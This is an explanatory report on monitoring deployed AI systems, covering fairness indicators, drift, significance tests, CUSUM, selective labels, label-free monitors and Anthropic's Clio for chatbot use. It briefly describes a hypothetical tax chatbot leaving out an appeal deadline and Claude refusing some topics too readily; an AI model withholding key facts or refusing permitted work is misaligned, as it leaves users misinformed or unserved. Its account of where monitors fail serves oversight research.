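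Medicine already has rules for experiments on people. Van de Poel sorted the articles of the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American "Common Rule" under four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and justice. He then rewrote them for technology as sixteen conditions. The seven below bear most directly on monitoring a system and stopping it. The tax department examples are invented.

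| Condition | What it might mean for the tax department |
|---|---|
| Someone monitors data and risks while protecting privacy | Staff compare selections across groups without seeing taxpayers' names |
| The experimenters are able and willing to adapt or stop | Inspectors can take over the selection at short notice |
| They scale up consciously | The algorithm starts in one district |
| They divide responsibilities clearly | A named official checks the results, and another can suspend the algorithm |
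| Democratically legitimised bodies approve | Parliament votes on the trial |
| The people exposed can influence the experiment, including its monitoring and stopping | Taxpayers' representatives help decide what to measure |
| They can withdraw | A taxpayer can ask for an inspector to make the selection instead |

The condition about stopping requires willingness as well as ability. A department that can switch off its AI system still fails the condition if no minister would ever agree to lose the revenue.

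Doctors ask each participant in a trial for informed consent, and some writers on engineering ethics have proposed the same for technology. Van de Poel thinks this seldom works. Developers often cannot identify everyone a technology will affect. Even if they could, a single refusal would block even a very beneficial project. Developers also cannot properly inform people about risks that are still unknown. He therefore replaces individual consent with collective approval. Because a majority might approve something that sacrifices a few people, he adds protections for individuals, such as the right to withdraw, extra care for vulnerable people, and compensation for irreversible harm.

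Participants in a data donation project can easily withdraw by no longer sharing their data. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* extends the framework to work, where withdrawing is much harder because an employee who refuses to work with a new system may have to find another job. Taxpayers cannot leave the tax system at all. People who cannot withdraw from a system should have more say in monitoring and stopping it, because they have no other protection against a majority that is content with it.

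Van de Poel treats each condition as an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override, and he expects people to revise the list of conditions as they gain experience with it. This makes the framework adaptable, but it also lets an operator who finds a condition inconvenient claim to have a stronger reason. Van de Poel leaves such disputes to public debate.

### Could a system look after its own values?

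All these proposals need people to watch the system and step in, whereas machine ethics would build moral reasoning into the system itself. In 2023, Van de Poel thought such reasoning was far off, partly because nobody fully understands what human moral ability consists of. He says that if responsible AI depended on artificial moral reasoning, there would be good reason for a moratorium on AI. He also objects that building in moral reasoning would add complexity. This objection applies even if the system reasons well, because complex and tightly connected systems tend to be more vulnerable to unforeseen events.

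Some developers now train language models on written statements of the values the models should follow. These models can work out how a principle applies to a case the statement does not mention, so it's no longer convincing to say that artificial moral reasoning is simply unavailable. Van de Poel's reason for doubting it, that we lack a good account of what moral ability consists of, remains more convincing. Without such an account, developers cannot establish that a model has moral ability by inspecting the model, so they have to look at how it behaves in tests and in use.

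Such models also do less than machine ethicists hoped for. Van de Poel criticised systems that would keep their own development within moral bounds, whereas here the developer writes the statement, trains the model on it and decides when to revise the statement or the model. In VSD's terms, the statement resembles the norms at the middle level of a value hierarchy, written out in prose.

The objection about complexity still has merit. Suppose the tax department's chatbot is trained to follow a statement of values, which includes being honest and being gentle with people in distress. A frightened taxpayer asks about a fine, and the chatbot comforts her but leaves out the deadline for appeal. Nobody wrote a rule telling it to do this, and the designers may not have foreseen how the two values would combine. But a chatbot without this training might give far worse answers. Finding out whether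 the training prevents more harm than it causes requires measurement, because a general argument about complex systems cannot settle it.

Van de Poel presents human control as the alternative to machine ethics, but in this form the two are fairly compatible, because a published statement of values gives monitors something to compare a model's behaviour with. Someone other than the developer should also make the comparison, since the developer chose the values and sells the model.

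### Who judges that a redesign is needed?

Umbrello and van de Poel tell designers to monitor a system and redesign it "as needed", but they do not say who decides when a redesign is needed or what threshold to use. Suppose the tax department finds that its algorithm flags honest citizens from one ethnic group a fifth more often than honest citizens from other groups. Its managers may find this acceptable because the algorithm catches fraud, while the affected citizens may find it outrageous. Both sides can accept the monitoring data and still disagree about whether to redesign the algorithm.

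Critics found a similar gap in VSD long before anyone extended it past launch. In *What Values in Design?* (2011), Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that asking stakeholders for their values cannot separate "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims" (quoted in *Design Patterns for the Common Good*, 2025). If she is right, the tax department could interview every taxpayer and still not know whether it should suspend the algorithm. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* draws on her work and that of Jacobs and Huldtgren to object that VSD also gives no justification for trading one value against another and obscures the influence of practitioners. That influence probably grows after launch, because the organisation that interprets the data usually also pays for the redesign.

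Manders-Huits's remedy was to add a substantive ethical theory to VSD. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* gives the example of Aimee van Wynsberghe's care-centred version for healthcare robots, whose criteria for judging designs are attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. A theory can help designers to rank values. The tax department might use one to conclude that unfair suspicion is worse than lost revenue. But the theory is unlikely to determine how much unfair suspicion justifies switching the algorithm off, and the department would still need someone with the authority to apply it.

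In *The Need for Deployment Norms in Value Sensitive Data-Sharing Infrastructures*, Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues (2026) address authority more directly, arguing that VSD helps to identify the values at stake but cannot by itself justify a binding decision to deploy a system. Agreement among stakeholders does not show which value should take priority when values conflict, and VSD has no set procedure for deciding. If nobody resolves the conflict openly, whoever configures the system does so in effect, and responsibility then spreads across so many organisations that it is hard to hold anyone to account. The paper is about decisions made before the launch of governments' data-sharing systems, not about AI, but a decision to suspend or redesign a system in use is just as binding and needs just as much justification.

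Van de Wal and colleagues call this the boundary of VSD's scope, not a defect in it. The best reply to the objection builds on that view. A design method can show that a system is failing people without having the authority to rule on it. Democratic societies have parliaments, regulators and courts for that. Van de Poel's conditions for experiments support this view, since they require clear responsibilities, approval by a democratic body and a say for the people exposed.

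The proposals could also be combined to set a threshold, although Umbrello and van de Poel do not do this. A respected value is a limit, and a falsifiable requirement states that limit precisely enough to test whether the system has crossed it. Before launch, the tax department could therefore publish a rule that if the algorithm flags honest citizens from any ethnic group over 10% more often than others for three months, inspectors will take over the selection until an outside body agrees to restart the algorithm. The 10% figure would be a political choice, which parliament could make after hearing from taxpayers. Setting it in advance would at least prevent managers from deciding what counts as serious after seeing the results.

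This works less well for promoted values. If the department only has to find "as much fraud as possible", no particular amount counts as failure. People also can't set a threshold for a value that nobody has recognised yet, which de Reuver and colleagues think happened with violence against women on ride-sharing platforms. In such cases someone has to use judgement, but the department can still decide beforehand who that will be and give outsiders the right to demand a review.

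Even a clear threshold is useless without the right data. To apply its rule, the department would have to know the ethnicity of the people it flags, which it had decided to keep out of the algorithm.

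## What must be recorded, and how is a real change told from chance?

The tax department can keep ethnicity out of its algorithm and still record it to check the results. The algorithm uses one file, and a small monitoring team uses another that links each decision to the taxpayer's ethnic group. The team has to decide what to calculate before it collects anything, because that determines which records it needs.

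### Turning freedom from bias into a number

An indicator is a number calculated regularly to check whether a system still serves a value. The department can derive one by starting with freedom from bias and working down the value hierarchy. The norm might be that honest taxpayers should run the same risk of investigation whatever their ethnicity. The relevant measure is then the false-positive rate, which is the share of honest declarations that the algorithm flags. If it flags 1,000 of a group's 10,000 honest declarations, the rate for that group is 10%. The indicator is the gap between one group's rate and everyone else's, in percentage points.

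The simplest alternative measure of bias is demographic parity, which compares how often the algorithm flags members of each group, honest or not. The department could calculate it the next day, since it doesn't have to know who committed fraud. But as *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) points out, demographic parity ignores background factors that may matter to fairness. If one group did commit more fraud, an algorithm that made no mistakes would fail the test.

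The choice also depends on which mistake does more harm. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) apply this in *KAISEN* to hospital software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A false alarm leads to needless blood tests and tired staff, while a missed case can kill, so they would compare how often the software misses sepsis in each group. At the tax department, a false alarm harms an honest person and a missed fraud harms mainly the treasury, so the false-positive rate is the first to compare. Missed fraud still matters for fairness, because an algorithm that overlooks one group's fraud favours that group.

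The indicator then needs a baseline and an alarm threshold. Suppose tests before launch found a false-positive rate of 10% in every group, so the baseline gap is zero. (That rate would be high for a real tax office, but it simplifies the arithmetic.) Suppose also that the department decides to act on a gap of 4 points, which would mean the algorithm flags 14 of every 100 honest declarations from one group and 10 of every 100 from the others. That limit is a political choice, but the department can use statistics to work out how many declarations it must check to enforce it.

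### What the log must hold

*Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) treats fairness as something to check while a system runs. Its monitor needs four facts about each case: the person's group, the other features the system uses, the decision and the true outcome. A department needs a fuller log if it wants to explain and correct a problem as well as notice it.

| Record | Why the department needs it |
|---|---|
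| Inputs, exactly as the algorithm received them | To see whether declarations have changed, and to rerun a disputed case |
| Output, both the score and the flag | To calculate how often the algorithm flags each group |
| Version of the model and its settings | To match a change in results to a change in the system, and to know which version to restore |
| Reason for the investigation: a flag, a tip-off or a random draw | To correct for the way the department picks cases |
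| Human overrides | To separate the algorithm's effect from the inspectors' |
| Later outcomes, with dates, including appeals | To supply ground-truth labels, the correct answers that show whether a flag was right |
| Group membership, or a substitute for it | To compare groups |

It is easy to forget to record when inspectors override the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm flags 14% of one group's honest declarations and inspectors drop half of those flags. Honest taxpayers in that group then have a 7% chance of being investigated. A team that logged only the investigations would conclude that the algorithm was fine, and would be unprepared for the rise in wrongful investigations when the department cut the number of inspectors and fewer false flags were dropped.

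The team should record the date of each outcome, because outcomes arrive late and sometimes change. An inspector may record fraud in March and lose the appeal two years later. Straightforward cases also tend to close first, so this spring's closed cases are not a fair sample of all the cases from this spring. The team should compare each year's declarations at the same age, say twelve months after filing.

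Group membership is the hardest item to obtain, because the law often forbids organisations to collect it in order to prevent discrimination. Researchers then estimate each person's likely ethnicity from their surname and address. McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, warn that the errors in these estimates often correlate with the outcome under study, which generally makes disparities look smaller than they are. They propose a statistical correction that makes further use of surnames, and apply it to American tax data to see who benefits from the mortgage interest deduction. If the department finds a gap using estimated ethnicity, the gap is probably real and may be larger than it looks, but there may also be a gap where it finds none.

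Collecting the information directly brings other problems. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, studied the records of more than 5 million American patients, many of whom had their race recorded only some time after they first became patients. The delays differed between racial groups. The researchers recalculated how common conditions were in each group using only the data a clinic would have had at the time, and the results were often wrong by 10 percentage points or more. Estimating the missing entries from names and addresses helped little, even though the estimates were fairly accurate for individuals. Errors that large would make a 4-point threshold unreliable. The department might do better to ask a random sample of taxpayers for their ethnicity, and try to get answers from all of them, than to wait for incomplete records on everyone to be filled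 in.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change, after launch, in a system's inputs or in how they relate to the correct answers. Let X be the contents of a declaration and Y the correct answer, honest or fraudulent. Any of three things can change: P(X), how common each kind of declaration is; P(Y), how common fraud is; and P(Y given X), the probability of fraud in a declaration with particular contents.

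| What changes | Usual name | Example | Visible without ground-truth labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X) | Covariate shift | More people declare income from online platforms | Yes |
| P(Y) | Label shift | Fraud becomes more common in a recession | Indirectly, and only under an assumption |
| P(Y given X) | Concept drift | Fraudsters take over an exemption that used to be a sign of honesty | No |

Under the strict definitions in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025), each kind of change leaves something different constant. Covariate shift doesn't change P(Y given X), concept drift doesn't change P(X), and label shift doesn't change what honest and fraudulent declarations look like. Real changes rarely fit just one of these definitions. If fraudsters discover an exemption, for instance, more people will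 claim it, so P(X) changes along with P(Y given X).

Under the label shift assumption, the team can estimate how common fraud has become without investigating anyone. Suppose that in tests the algorithm flagged 80% of fraudulent declarations and 10% of honest ones, and that 5% of declarations were fraudulent. It would then flag 13.5% of all declarations. If it now flags 17%, and fraudulent and honest declarations each still look the way they used to, the share of fraud must have risen to 10%, because 80% of 10 plus 10% of 90 is 17. But if the flags went up because honest people's declarations had changed, this calculation would give the wrong answer.

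No such method can detect pure concept drift. If the declarations look the same as last year's and the algorithm has not changed, it produces the same flags, however many of them are now wrong. To detect the drift, someone has to investigate some cases and establish the correct answers.

Not every visible change is harmful. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and industry practice, notes that methods that compare data distributions need no labels but may detect shifts that don't affect performance. For example, a population can age by a year without making the algorithm less accurate.

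A change in the inputs may come from a data-processing fault rather than a change in the world. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a music streaming service that predicts which users will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, in which case more of them will cancel, or because a faulty processing step fails to match users to their listening records and fills in zeros. The data look much the same in both cases.

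The team simulated both events and a mixture of them, and tried two ways of estimating the model's current performance without new labels. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble today's, which makes sense if the population has changed. Optimal transport pairs today's records with old ones and keeps the old labels, which makes sense if only the recording has changed. The table shows how far each method's estimate of the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was from the true value.

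| What happened | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity records went missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true, but otherwise did worse than assuming nothing had happened. Leest and colleagues propose logging faults in the data processing as they occur, then reproducing them on old labelled data alongside the change in population. This generally gave better estimates in their experiments on real datasets with simulated faults. More simply, the tax department could check with the people who run the database before retraining anything.

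### Is the gap real?

Suppose the team checks 100 honest declarations from each of two groups and finds that the algorithm flagged 14 from one group and 10 from the other. A two-sample test estimates how often a difference at least this large would occur by chance if the algorithm treated both groups alike. Here it would occur about 38% of the time, so the team has learned very little. If the team checks 1,030 from each group and finds 144 and 103 flags, the rates are still about 14% and 10%, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance only about 0.5% of the time.

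By convention, many researchers count a result as significant if luck would produce it less than 5% of the time. A team that follows this rule will raise a false alarm in 5% of tests when nothing is wrong. It also needs enough cases to notice a real problem. The probability of noticing one of a given size is called the test's power, and 80% is a common target. The number of cases needed per group is roughly

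n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. For rates of 10% and 14% this gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1204) / 0.0016, or about 1,030 labelled honest declarations from each group.

Stricter limits require much larger samples. To tell 10% from 12%, the department would need about 3,840 honest declarations per group. A published rule to act whenever the algorithm flags one group's honest taxpayers 10% more often than others' would mean telling 10% from 11%, which takes about 14,700 per group. If one group files only 2% of honest declarations, the team would have to draw more than 50,000 at random to get 1,030 from that group, so it should sample small groups more heavily.

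A reassuring result from a small sample is weak evidence. Roy and colleagues observe that an audit may find no disparity because there is none, because the auditors looked at the wrong features, or because the group was too small, and that the printed output looks the same in all three cases. The department should publish the smallest gap it could have detected alongside the gap it found.

Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If the department runs twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level and nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Officials who investigate a few false alarms will start to ignore alarms. The department can demand stronger evidence each month, for example by dividing the 5% by twelve, but to keep 80% power it would then need about 1,800 declarations per group each month instead of 1,030.

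Such tests can't practically detect very rare harms. Suppose a fault, such as ordering the seizure of the wrong person's bank account, occurs once in 100,000 cases. The chance of seeing no example in n cases is 0.99999 to the power n, so the department would have to review about 300,000 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one. It needs to hear from people whose accounts it wrongly seizes, and to act on a single confirmed case without waiting for statistical significance.

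### Adding up small changes

Separate monthly tests waste information, because four slightly bad months in a row are more worrying than one. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a rule from factory quality control that adds them up. It keeps a running score S, which the team updates each month:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − baseline − k)

Here x(t) is this month's value of the indicator and k is an allowance for ordinary fluctuation, usually half the change the team wants to catch. The score S rises when the indicator exceeds the baseline by more than k and falls otherwise, but it never drops below zero, so a long run of good months cannot offset a later problem. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit, h.

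Suppose the team can label 200 honest declarations per group each month. Chance alone will then move the measured gap by several points, and a single month's gap would have to reach about 6 points to be significant. The team wants to catch a gap of 4 points, so it sets k at 2. It sets h at 8 and uses a baseline of zero.

| Month | Measured gap, x(t) | Gap minus baseline and k | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
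| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 9 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off in month 6, although no single month's result is significant. With these settings and normally distributed noise, a false alarm would occur about once in 15 years, and a true gap of 4 points would set off the alarm after about five months on average. A rule applied to each month separately, with a limit high enough to give equally few false alarms, would take about eight months. The team would run a second score to catch a gap in the opposite direction.

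*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct failing medical AI, recommends CUSUM for subtle, gradual changes. Tests of CUSUM on differences between groups have had mixed results. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports few false alarms and short delays. Roy and colleagues had more trouble with CUSUM on 16 simulated diseases. Whether it raised false alarms or missed real shifts depended much more on which random set of simulated patients they used than on the disease, so a limit tuned on one set failed on another. Failure rates from simulated patients can't be applied to real hospitals, but the finding is a good reason not to copy h from another system. The tax department could test the rule on several past years of its own declarations to see how often it would have raised an alarm, and repeat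 the test when the population changes.

### The case for formal tests in medicine

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should routinely use tests with known error rates. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after launch. Where monitoring happens, they say, clinicians often do it manually and intermittently, using averages that can hide a decline in the tool's performance for one group of patients. By the time a doctor notices the decline, patients may already have been harmed.

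One proposal is for hospitals to monitor a model in stages. A hospital first tests whether its data have changed since before launch. If they have, it tests whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a margin fixed in advance, or below a required minimum. If performance has fallen that far, the hospital looks for the patients affected, collects labels for them and recalibrates the model. The margin is important because a big hospital has so many cases that even a trivial decline can be statistically significant. A further test compares where the model's mistakes occur before and after launch, which can reveal that errors have moved from one group to another even if the total is the same.

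Starting the sequence with the data is a weakness. A hospital that tests only the inputs at this stage because labels are scarce will miss pure concept drift and never reach the performance test. The tax department should label a few cases every month, whether or not the inputs have changed.

Dolin and colleagues discuss three other approaches. A model could keep learning and adapt to change by itself, but this needs frequent labels, makes it hard to tell which version did what, and can lead the model to follow random noise. Bayesian change-point detection calculates the probability that a change has just occurred, but it depends on prior estimates that clinics rarely have. Conformal methods avoid most assumptions about how the data are distributed, but they assume that the order of the cases carries no information. Dolin and colleagues call this assumption fragile in hospitals, where cases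 from the same ward or season resemble one another.

That last criticism also applies to their own proposal, which assumes that the cases within each period are independent. At the tax department, one accountant might make the same mistake in 300 clients' declarations. A test that counts these as 300 separate pieces of evidence will greatly overstate the strength of the evidence, and its error rates will no longer be guaranteed.

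Their paper is also a position paper, with a clear framework and a list of unsolved problems but no evidence that hospitals which adopt the framework catch more failures. It covers models that predict something, such as a diagnosis, and leaves out language models, whose answers vary between attempts and often have no single correct version. Its case against the present habit of occasional manual checks is still convincing, because an organisation that has never worked out its error rates cannot interpret a year with few reported failures.

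### The declarations nobody investigates

All the calculations so far assume that the department can label a random selection of declarations. In practice, it learns the truth only about those it investigates. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes this as the problem of selective labels, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. Doctors face it too, since they order tests mainly for patients they already suspect of being ill.

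This damages some indicators more than others. For example, an algorithm might flag 1,400 of a group's 10,000 declarations. Inspectors investigate all 1,400 and find 400 frauds and 1,000 honest taxpayers. Nobody knows how much fraud there is among the other 8,600.

| Fraud among the unflagged | False-positive rate | Share of all fraud that the algorithm misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.4% | 0% |
| 2% | 10.6% | 30% |
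| 10% | 11.4% | 68% |

The false-positive rate barely changes, because most unflagged taxpayers are honest. So the department can estimate its main indicator fairly well from flagged cases alone, provided it investigates all of them and fraud is rare. But it cannot tell from those cases how much fraud the algorithm misses, or whether the algorithm misses more in one group than in another.

The remedy is to investigate some unflagged declarations at random and weight the results. If the team investigates every flagged declaration and one in fifty of the others, each unflagged declaration it investigates must count fifty times. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives an example of the error that results from averaging audited cases without weights. The true average is 0.5, and auditors examine every case in the higher-scoring half. If they also examine one in ten of the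 rest, the unweighted average is about 0.70. Weighting can correct this, but only if every case has some chance of being audited, however small.

Statistical corrections made without a random sample are less dependable. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that the standard ones often fail for selective labels. The problem is harder when the decision-maker knows things that are not in the records, as a judge does after watching a defendant in court. In that situation, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can only narrow the answer to a range, unless it adds further assumptions about how the judge chose. A random draw avoids this problem because nobody's private knowledge influences it.

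*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) used random audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to estimate what share of people at each income level understate their tax. The share rose steadily with income, and the largest corrections were in the top tenth. Yet in the most recent years of the data, the IRS had been auditing the lowest earners as often as the highest. Records of ordinary audits could not have reliably shown how understatement varies with income, because they cover only the people whom the IRS already thought worth auditing.

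Random audits put mostly honest people through an investigation for the sake of a statistic. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) looks for ways to keep the number of random audits low, and finds that even a 10% random sample, too small for ordinary estimation methods, can reduce bias in population estimates by a factor of more than 2.5. The department could reduce the burden further by making random checks less thorough than full investigations, but they would miss more fraud.

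### Working with few labels, or none

Labels remain scarce even with a random sample, so researchers have tried to get more information from each one. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many guesses from a second model. Suppose the second model estimates from thousands of declarations that the tax algorithm is wrong 8% of the time. On a small sample that inspectors have also checked, its estimate is 7%, but the true figure is 9%. The second model seems to underestimate the error rate by 2 points, so the team corrects the 8% estimate to 10%. A poor second model makes the result less precise but does not bias it.

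The method raises an alarm when the algorithm's average error since launch clearly exceeds its original level by more than a set tolerance. Its error guarantee holds however often the team checks, which removes the problem of the twelve monthly tests. One experiment gradually added noise to images that a model had to classify, with one labelled and fifteen unlabelled images at each step. The true error passed the limit at step 600. The method gave the alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the labelled images gave it at about step 800. A method that used no labels gave no alarm. In a second experiment, a language model began to receive questions that were too hard for it. Its error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530.

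The second model's guesses shortened the delay by about a fifth in one case and an eighth in the other, which is useful but modest. The default setting allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, and a stricter setting would have taken longer. Unlike CUSUM, the method averages over the whole period since launch, so it reacts slowly to trouble in an old system. If the error rate is 10% for two years and then jumps to 16%, the average takes another year to reach 12%.

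Other researchers try to do without labels. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that uses many slightly different versions of a model, all of which fit the training data. These versions mostly agree on familiar cases, and the monitor raises an alarm if they disagree much more on new ones. With samples of 50 cases, it detected 99% of harmful shifts in images of lymph nodes from different hospitals, 74% in a set of everyday photographs and 69% in heart disease records. The last figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs.

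They also tested the monitor on hospital records, using a model that predicted which patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 worked about as well on later patients, and the monitor correctly gave few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients of other ages, performance fell and the monitor detected it. That is better than a simple test of the inputs, which would have flagged any large enough change, whether or not it hurt performance. But disagreement between versions depends only on the inputs and the model. If a new treatment made the same patients more likely to survive, the versions would agree as much as before while their predictions went wrong. Label-free monitors can give a useful early warning between audits, but the department would still need them.

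### What the indicators miss

Even a well-measured indicator tends to become unreliable when people use it as a target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose the minister promises to close the gap in false-positive rates, which stand at 14% for one group and 10% for the rest. The department can do this by flagging more honest people from the other groups until everyone's rate is 14%. The indicator would then show no gap, even though more honest taxpayers would be under investigation than before. Inspectors could also start recording trivial slips as fraud, so that fewer of the people they investigate count as honest.

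The department can make this harder by tracking the rates as well as the gap, and by asking an outside body to re-examine a sample of the fraud findings. It can also keep some checks that no manager's bonus depends on. These measures aren't foolproof, because people who want to meet a target will look for whatever nobody is measuring.

Organisations also tend to measure what is easy. The tax department's computers already count flags, processing times and revenue, but not the months a family waits for a frozen refund or the shame of a visit from an inspector. Two groups could have the same false-positive rate while investigations of one take three times as long, because the department sends its letters in a language that many people in that group read badly. For similar reasons, Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to track changes in treatment, workflow delays and what happens to patients,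 as well as the model's accuracy. The tax department could start by asking people what their investigation was like.

The team would also have to choose which groups to compare. Five ethnic groups, two sexes, six age bands and ten regions make 600 combinations. Testing each at the 5% level would produce about 30 false alarms even if there were no bias, and most of the combinations would contain too few people to show a real problem. So the team will usually test a handful of groups that somebody already suspects the algorithm of treating badly. Bias against a group nobody suspected, such as young widows in one port city, will probably not appear in the monthly figures.

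## How do chatbot makers monitor use, and has it led them to change course?

The tax department uses its algorithm to answer one question about each declaration, and an inspector can later find out whether the answer was right, but a general-purpose chatbot is used for many different tasks. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) sorted a million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, into thousands of kinds of task. People used it to build websites and draft emails, but also to interpret dreams, model road traffic and run fantasy games. Before launch, a developer can test a chatbot only for problems that somebody has thought of.

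Developers usually have no correct answer to compare a chatbot's reply with. If a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband, many replies would be acceptable and many others harmful. Even the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies to people in distress for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Developers also can't see much of the harm, because a log shows what the chatbot advised but not what the user did next.

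### Ways to watch a chatbot

Developers combine several methods, because each one misses something.

| Method | How it works | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A program scores each message or conversation for a known kind of harm, such as fraud | Harms that nobody trained it to recognise |
| Model as grader | A language model reads a conversation and rates it by written instructions | Mistakes that the grader would make too |
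| User ratings | People click thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Answers that please people and harm them |
| A/B test | A small share of users gets a new version, and the developer compares the results with the old one | Slow effects, and anything the developer does not measure |
| Clustering | A program groups similar conversations so that analysts can see what people are doing | Rare events |

Developers can check one monitoring method against another. Tamkin and colleagues had a version of Claude read a random sample of conversations and rate how worrying each was, from 1 to 5. They then compared its ratings with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers for each group of similar conversations. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

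The disagreements were more useful. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, possibly because CVs are full of personal details, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster does. They had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules prohibit. They flagged only 31% of one group of role-play conversations with "sensitive themes".

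Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's ratings as correct for this comparison. If the model and the classifiers both overlook some kind of harm, they will appear to agree. Finding that harm would require people to read a random sample of conversations, and users may not want strangers to read theirs.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations in a day and 0.1% of them are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

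| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are right, or about 9%. The classifier rarely flags a harmless conversation, but harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1. If the company suspended every flagged account, it would punish about ten innocent people for each guilty one. Anthropic therefore has staff review suspicious cases before it acts on Clio's results.

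Many harms are much rarer than 0.1%. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of conversations included requests that broke the company's election rules. At that rate, the same classifier would be right about once in every 500 alarms.

A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose another program with the same error rates re-examines the 10,940 flagged conversations. It would flag about 900 of the harmful ones and 100 of the harmless ones, so 90% of the conversations still flagged would be harmful. In practice, the two programs are likely to misjudge the same conversations, such as those about monsters, so the improvement will be smaller.

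False alarms also make it hard to estimate how common a harm is. In the example, the classifier flags 1.09% of conversations, eleven times the true share. The company can correct for this only if it knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If it assumes a rate of 1% and the real rate is 1.1%, it will conclude that harm is twice as common as it is, and if the real rate is 0.9%, it will conclude that there is no harm.

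Small numbers add to the uncertainty. Anthropic's election analysis used 250,000 conversations from one week. If the 0.002% refers to that whole sample, it amounts to five conversations, and a true rate twice as high could produce a count that low by chance.

### Clio, step by step

A classifier looks for harms that somebody has already described. Anthropic built Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", to show analysts what people were doing without telling it what to look for. It works in six steps:

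1. Extract features. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio also records simple counts, such as the number of messages.
2. Group the answers. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts them into clusters.
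3. Drop small clusters. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, since its description might identify someone.
4. Describe the rest. A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. Audit the descriptions. Another model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.
6. Arrange the clusters. Clio sorts them into broader categories and shows them to analysts on a map.

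Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on nearly 20,000 invented chats whose topics they knew, and it put 94% in the right category. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense is a weak reason for a company not to monitor use.

Anthropic has acted on findings from Clio. Staff used it to find a large cluster in which many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated, concluded that one operation was running the accounts to produce spam, and removed them. When Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, staff used Clio to look for misuse they had not foreseen, and adjusted their safeguards.

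Anthropic has also used Clio to make Claude less restrictive. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic staff who used the tool to find topics where Claude refused too readily. They then hired people to write training examples on those topics, so they did not have to train on users' conversations.

Clio is much worse at measuring how common a harm is. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), written for outside researchers, warns that Clio's descriptions tend to exaggerate. If analysts ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in every one, and may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data will also produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends counting with fixed categories and using the clusters only to learn what each category contains.

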